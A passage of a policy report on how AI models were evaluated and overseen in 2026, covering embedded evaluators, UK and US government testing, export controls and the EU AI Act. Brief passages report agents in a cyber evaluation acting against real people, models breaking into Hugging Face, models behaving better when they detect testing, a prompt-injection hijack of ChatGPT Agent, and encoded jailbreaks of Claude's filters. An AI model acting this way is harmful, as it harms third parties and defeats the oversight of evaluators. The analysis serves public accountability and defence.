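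The timing suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. All these pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies and drawn lawmakers' attention, so they are evidence of what companies do under pressure. They don't show what a company would do about a danger that only its own staff knew of. The companies also chose what to pause and when to resume, and outsiders had little way to check either decision. The safety index found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's own safety advisory group, and that it was unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

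In February, Anthropic weakened its written pledge to pause, but in the summer it paused some of its training. The company was more cautious than it had promised to be, so its policy was a poor guide to its conduct. This should make both sides of the debate less confident, because a company may show more or less restraint than its pledge suggests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". These outsiders, called embedded evaluators, work within a company and can see its systems and question its staff while it is still building a model.

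Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why embedding evaluators could be much more useful than a test just before release. Such a test would have come too late to catch the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. Some risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual.

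Outside evaluators already had some access before the pledges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The companies took part months before the summer's incidents became public.

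Six days after the September pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. They also said that no company should own its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.

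Anthropic's first choice did not meet that standard. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it named Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and agreed to pay for the work directly. Its second announcement was stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks. "Employee-like" is Anthropic's description, so METR's reports will be the better guide to what the team could see. METR has shown that it will publish uncomfortable findings. In early November it released an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, which led to calls for new regulation.

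OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. The four organisations have different subjects and work under different limits.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's approval to discuss substance with employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
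| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

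Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the fairest assessment. He welcomes the programme because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, and he also says that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notices that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the stronger pledge of 12 September. A company that has made several overlapping promises can choose which one to be judged by. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the evaluators may investigate. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

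Some of the contract terms are better than critics suggest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly how its access was limited. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

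The restriction on internal models is much more worrying. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so Transluce could not include a similar discovery in its public report. It would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full version. That is better than nobody outside the company's management knowing, but customers and lawmakers would not find out. Similarly, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently.

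Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive company information, and that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the possibility of being dismissed may be enough to stop an employee from telling an evaluator about a problem.

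Transluce's pilot began in early December and was to last six weeks. A broader assessment was planned for early 2027, but its details were still unsettled. If OpenAI then grants the access it refused for the pilot, its explanation that it was starting cautiously will be much more believable.

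## What government testing by agreement has delivered

By the end of 2026, government testers had been examining models by agreement for about three years, far longer than the evaluators OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that autumn. That is long enough to ask which models the government testers saw, what they found and whether anyone fixed the problems.

### From Bletchley Park to the May 2026 agreements

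Governments gained access to unreleased models slowly. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given UK AISI pre-release access. One reason was that developers didn't want to go through a separate test in every country.

The British and American institutes responded by signing a memorandum of understanding to work together. In August 2024 the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, said the institute would work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that by the end of its first year it had reported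 results on four models and run several tests before models were released.

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published their reports once the models were available. The American testers used publicly known techniques to get past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model anyway, which was defensible because other models had the same weakness, but the testers could not have stopped a less defensible release.

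In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI. Under the terms outlined in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can take part, including in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST did not list the models or say how many of the tests led a developer to change anything, so the count is a better measure of how much testing took place than of whether it made models safer.

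The three new participants had reasons to sign besides goodwill. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that several draft bills would have given CAISI permanent powers and made evaluation compulsory. Anthropic's Mythos had also just shown that a new model could find serious flaws in every major operating system. Signing under this kind of pressure is roughly what the economic models of regulatory threats predict.

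A company can withdraw from its agreement at any time, and CAISI cannot demand a model or delay its release. Meta was not among the five participants in May. The public also learned little about the new agreements, because their details later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website (Rozen, Acharya and Shakil, Reuters, June).

UK AISI's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to a government annual report cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Microsoft also has a testing agreement with the British institute, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

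| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers known to take part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft; Google DeepMind through a research agreement |
| Reported output | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Dozens of vulnerabilities found before release |
| Publication | Had stopped publishing reports on models by August 2026 | Publishes selected results |
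| Power to delay a release | None | None |

### Flaws that developers repaired

The best-documented repair involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI to look for security flaws in it. Early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version and found two new flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which instructions in material the agent reads take over its behaviour.

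The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This is unusually good evidence that government testers add something to a company's own assessment, because the company's engineers had underestimated the danger. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, since the product was already in use when the testers broke it.

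UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, before the release of either ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5. Its testers looked for ways to make OpenAI's systems help with biological misuse, and OpenAI gave them tools that the public doesn't have. In a roughly weekly cycle, the testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again.

A government reviewer with a single 30-day window would have had time for about four such cycles. That is a reasonable argument against a rigid statutory test, though a law could require access throughout development.

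Anthropic has described similar work with both institutes on the filters that block dangerous requests to its Claude models. The testers found a way to encode harmful conversations so that an early version of the filters missed them. Anthropic then redesigned the system instead of fixing only that flaw, which probably protected it against related attacks too.

The companies wrote all these accounts themselves, and neither they nor the institutes have much reason to publicise a flaw that nobody repaired. A repair also doesn't prove that the developer would have missed the flaw without the government's help. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ people to attack their own models, and those people might have found the same flaws soon afterwards.

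The institutes could measure their contribution by asking each developer for a sealed list of the flaws its own staff had found, and opening it only after the government's test. Suppose the developer lists 20 flaws, the government finds 12, and six are on both lists. The government has then found six that the developer missed. The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. The developer caught half of the government's 12 flaws, so if its 20 are also half of all the flaws, there are 40. Together the teams found 26, which leaves about 14 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. A testing agreement could require this comparison without a new law.

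### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI's most striking result came out on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence authority, helped review the network's security. Testers gave each model access to the network but no login details, and told it to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the best-protected section.

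| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test depended on access that ordinary customers don't get, because the models ran with their safeguards disabled. A government might want evaluations like this even if it can't block a release. The NCSC, for example, used the result to tell British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

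UK AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a fair description of the models' skill, since larger budgets or better software around them could improve their performance. It is less convincing as a guide to how they would perform against real companies, because the test network had no human defenders, the testers had turned off some Windows protections, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

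The institute spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time it was used. Testers will therefore need harder tests almost continuously, whether or not the law requires testing. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September but did not publish the Zero Energy findings until about three months after the release.

The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Officials can test open-weight models without the developer's consent, but only after release, when it is too late to withdraw them.

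Government tests can do harm. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test designs. It resumed most evaluation activity in late September. A law that required many more tests of this kind would increase the danger unless governments first paid for secure places to run them.

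### Washington's request to test first

British access depended on the American government as well as on the companies. In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

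The known gap in UK AISI's access to leading models was serious but partial. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. However, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models, including GPT-6 Astra.

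Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos. The company may have been following the request, making its own decision, or being cautious because Washington had already blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the Telegraph's report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, long enough for UK AISI to miss its whole first round of tests on a model close to release.

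When a reporter asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. This uncertainty is a weakness of voluntary access. The companies could withhold a model without breaking British law, and they had more to fear from Washington than from London.

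A British law might have made it easier for the companies to refuse an informal American request. But it would not have guaranteed access, because the United States could have responded with a formal export ban. The law might not have covered Mythos 5.1 either, since a law on models released in Britain doesn't apply to one offered only to American organisations. Conversations between ministers and executives also restored the voluntary arrangement quickly, and these would have been much harder if the two countries' laws had conflicted.

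Politics can interfere with the American testers too. The Next Web reports that the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to direct CAISI, after four days. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the renamed agency to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had made the request about British access, so the same official could influence both how the government tests a model and when an ally sees it. Congress could pass a law giving the testing body more independence without making the tests compulsory.

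### Whether cooperation would survive a mandate

Developers have given the institutes private tools, models without safeguards and their engineers' time. Supporters of voluntary testing cite this cooperation, and fear that a legal duty would reduce it to the minimum that lawyers consider necessary. But it all took place without such a duty, so it can't show what would happen under one.

Under a mandate, companies would still benefit from having skilled testers attack their models for free and from what governments know about weapons and foreign hackers. Their other reasons for cooperating, such as the hope of avoiding legislation, might disappear. UK AISI prefers persuasion for now. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers establish good methods and says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements. This describes the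 institute's role and is not evidence that a mandate would fail.

Better evidence would come from comparing how one developer deals with two authorities, one that relies on its consent and one that can compel it to cooperate. The comparison should cover whether the developer gives both authorities models with the safeguards off, and whether its engineers answer both authorities' questions within days or send one authority's questions to lawyers first.

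## The American voluntary review of 2026 and the government's use of other powers

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of frontier models. In the same weeks it used export law to force Anthropic's best models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit a release. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system that Congress had never voted for.

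### The order that Trump did not sign in May

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity at the White House on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the leaked draft and the reported reasons for the cancellation. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly told Trump that people in the industry worried voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

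The draft allowed a review of up to 90 days before release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review took the full 90 days, officials would have about six models to test at once. A 30-day limit would reduce that to two.

On the other side, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him days before the planned signing to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as a federal response could be. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise in an emergency and probably overreach.

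### What the June order left open

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the review to a maximum of 30 days and kept the draft's denial that it created any licensing requirement. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits that denial to the section that sets up the review. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could restrict a model under export law without breaching the order. A third prevents anyone, including developers, from enforcing the order in court.

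The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", so a developer that wanted to test with those partners for a few weeks would have to wait longer before selling the model to everyone.

The review covers only hacking ability, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible problems. Major developers might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find a model's dangers. The order relied on existing budgets, and collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

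### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

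The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a few examples can't show everything the technique might have got Fable to do.

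Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model as capable as Mythos. Outsiders would need to see CAISI's assessment to judge.

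An unnamed official gave Axios a different explanation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the official as saying the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. On this account, the letter was a response to Anthropic's refusal to pause, and better safeguards alone would not have ended the restrictions.

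Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Mythos was the less protected version, but the government knew who would be using it. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless coding requests. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

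Anthropic had already let American and British officials test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but this voluntary testing did not protect the company from the letter. Anthropic then promised to give officials expanded early access to models and safeguards, assign staff to work alongside them, provide computing power and quickly report serious jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). According to DW, Lutnick cited commitments to detect security risks and cooperate with the government when he lifted the controls. Anthropic calls some of this a continuation of earlier work, but it negotiated the terms while its best products were off the market, so the terms are hard to call voluntary.

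### OpenAI's limited release

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few approved partners at first. Axios considered this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not a new desire to intervene.

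OpenAI agreed and began a preview with about 20 companies the next day. Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government approved the participating companies, which would be much closer to licensing than receiving a list of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government.

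The threat of export controls probably explains only part of OpenAI's cooperation. The company had been showing the model to officials since before Anthropic shut off Fable. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected to start with so few partners. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, once it had received what it called a green light from the government. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman told CNBC that the talks had been a "collaborative back and forth". A public list of what OpenAI changed during those talks would help show whether the delay made the model safer.

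### The framework that nobody published

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished on time. On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the White House did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

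Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the White House's decision not to publish the evaluation framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme less likely to work. Semafor reported that some in the industry feared companies left out of the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

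Officials have good reasons to keep the hacking tests classified, but those reasons don't justify hiding which models the review covers or how a developer can dispute a finding. Tech Policy Press suggests the government could keep its tests secret and still publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

Officials told companies that open-weight models were exempt for now, though they were considering whether to include them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. While the exemption lasts, the review leaves out the only models that a developer can't withdraw after release. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. By then, Conner (2026) was also asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, an issue Britain had just needed to settle with Washington.

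### Whether this was licensing

The fullest case that the government's actions amounted to licensing is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone. In his account, the government decided what standard a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could buy it.

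People with very different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, calls the order a disguised system of involuntary approval. It adds that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company must do to get a powerful model approved. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was heading for something more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy.

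Anthropic needed no approval to release Fable, and the government acted three days after the release, so the episode was closer to a product recall than licensing. OpenAI did wait for approval, but at the government's request rather than under a legal order. The administration maintains that the review is voluntary, and its cyber director has presented its plans as a way to secure AI without new rules, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*.

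Kessler's testimony is the best evidence against the administration's account. A congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway. An official in charge of export controls had thus told developers that declining the voluntary review could lead to compulsory restrictions. "De facto licensing" was a fair description of American policy in early summer for models as capable as Mythos.

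It is harder to say whether the description still held in the autumn, because the rules were secret. The clearest test would be for a developer to openly decline the review and release a model of that strength. If the government did nothing, the scheme would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

### Compulsion, secrecy and legal authority

These events involve three separate problems, and a law requiring evaluation would solve only some of them.

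| Problem | Would a law requiring review solve it? | Could a voluntary scheme solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could not safely refuse | No; it would make the compulsion official | Yes, if agencies stopped threatening those that refuse |
| The standards were secret | Yes, if it required officials to publish them | Yes, if officials chose to publish them |
| The legal basis was doubtful | Yes | Yes, because a review that companies can refuse needs little legal authority |

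The legal basis was weak. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers, often in China. This letter covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented. The letter also required no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

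Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the rules applied at all. One regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered users from everywhere. For people inside the United States, the government would also have to show that Anthropic "released" technology to them. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

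The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But Harvard Law Review points out that the rules exclude finished software from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court might never decide the question.

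The lawsuit also includes a free speech argument that Fable and its answers are informational materials. American courts are especially wary of rules that make people get official permission before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film-censorship procedure because it did not guarantee a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Courts have not settled whether access to an AI model deserves similar protection. If it does, a restriction that lasts "until further notice" and follows no published standard would be very hard to defend. Conner worries that officials could secretly make a release depend on what a model says about politics.

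Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect. The public could not read Lutnick's letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the government was punishing a company it disliked. That suspicion may be wrong, but it would have been much easier to dismiss under a published standard that applied equally to every developer.

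### The lessons each side draws

Supporters of mandates say that the government will intervene anyway when a model alarms officials, so Congress should set the rules beforehand. Anthropic took this view in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night the government ordered it to suspend access to its models. It argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process based in statute. The Center for American Progress would let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote by Congress to overrule them. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, so it objects mainly to how the government acted.

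Opponents of licensing see the episode as a warning that a government able to hold back a release can use that power to help friends and hurt critics, whether the power comes from export law or a new AI statute. They can also say that Sacks was right to fear that voluntary review would become licensing. But the power Lutnick used predated Trump's order, and he could have sent the same letter without it.

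The events of 2026 make a good case for limiting the government's discretion but a weaker one for making evaluation compulsory. A testing law alone would not have prevented the letter, because the Commerce Department would have kept its export powers. Congress would also have to restrict the use of those powers against AI models, as some pending bills would. The government could have met many of the objections without a mandate by publishing the framework and promising not to penalise companies that declined to take part.

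These events happened within a few months, under one administration that was already in a dispute with the company it restricted. Another government might use the same powers more fairly, or not use them at all. Nobody can say whether withdrawing Fable prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed on sale. The events also don't show how officials would behave under a statute with deadlines and judicial review, because the officials involved had neither.

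### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of a meeting on 29 September. Unlike the June order, it doesn't involve giving the government access to models. It deals with how companies supervise themselves, and The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out its four commitments:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
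- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

Monitoring during training could catch accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which can happen too early for the 30-day review. The National Law Review also defends the general approach because banks and public companies already use independent testing to check their managers' work. But the accord names no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

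The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, might be able to punish a company that broke these promises. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used that ban against companies that ignored privacy policies they had published voluntarily. It would generally have to show that a promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The accord's wording helps somewhat. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage about building trust with customers and the public, and another that commits the companies to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them.

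A case would still be difficult. A company could argue about what counts as a "robust" control, or say that customers never relied on the accord when they chose a model. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally seeks an order instead, and breaching that order can be very expensive. Facebook accepted one over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. An AI company might therefore face no federal fine until a second violation. The president also appoints the commissioners, and the current president has said that he prefers self-policing. State attorneys general may be quicker to act, as California's already has against OpenAI.

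The deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December make the promises easier to enforce, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December 2026. According to CNA, companies are also to form their internal teams and announce a process for introducing the controls by that day. Their minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before knowing which standards to apply. The companies aim to have a board committee meet by 31 January, but it might have very little to review.

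OpenAI and Anthropic need to do little to meet the auditor deadline, since they had already brought in outside evaluators. The deadline will reveal more about the other four signatories, particularly if they disclose who their auditors are, who pays them and what they may publish.

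## What laws that require evaluation have shown so far

Six companies have agreed under the White House accord to do some of the work that laws elsewhere already require. China has made many AI services pass an assessment before launch since August 2023. The European Union has required developers of the most powerful models to test them since August 2025, and California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it since January 2026. These laws are too new to show whether legal requirements prevent accidents, but they do show what legislators have been able to require, how long it took them, and how much companies still decide.

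### The European Union's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it, a tenth of the threshold in New York and California. The developer must do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
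- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in Europe;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

The developer does all this testing itself. In Europe, the maker of Heron, the invented model that can break into networks, could release it without a licence or an official test. The AI Office can check afterwards by demanding documents. If these don't show whether the company complied, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. It can then require the company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model.

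A developer that breaks these rules, or refuses to provide information or access, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion, a thousand times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. A company would have to take that seriously even if its chance of being caught were only one in four.

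The duties came into force a year before the Commission could fine developers for breaching them. That power began on 2 August 2026, so by December 2026 the Commission had held it for four months. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### A voluntary code inside a compulsory law

Article 55 refers to standardised methods of evaluation, but nobody has agreed on any. The EU's temporary solution is a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Developers can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show this in some other adequate way, and the Commission has said that they may receive more requests for information.

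The code's safety chapter is much more specific than the Act. Signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten days.

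Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it makes the legal duty depend on the supply of qualified evaluators.

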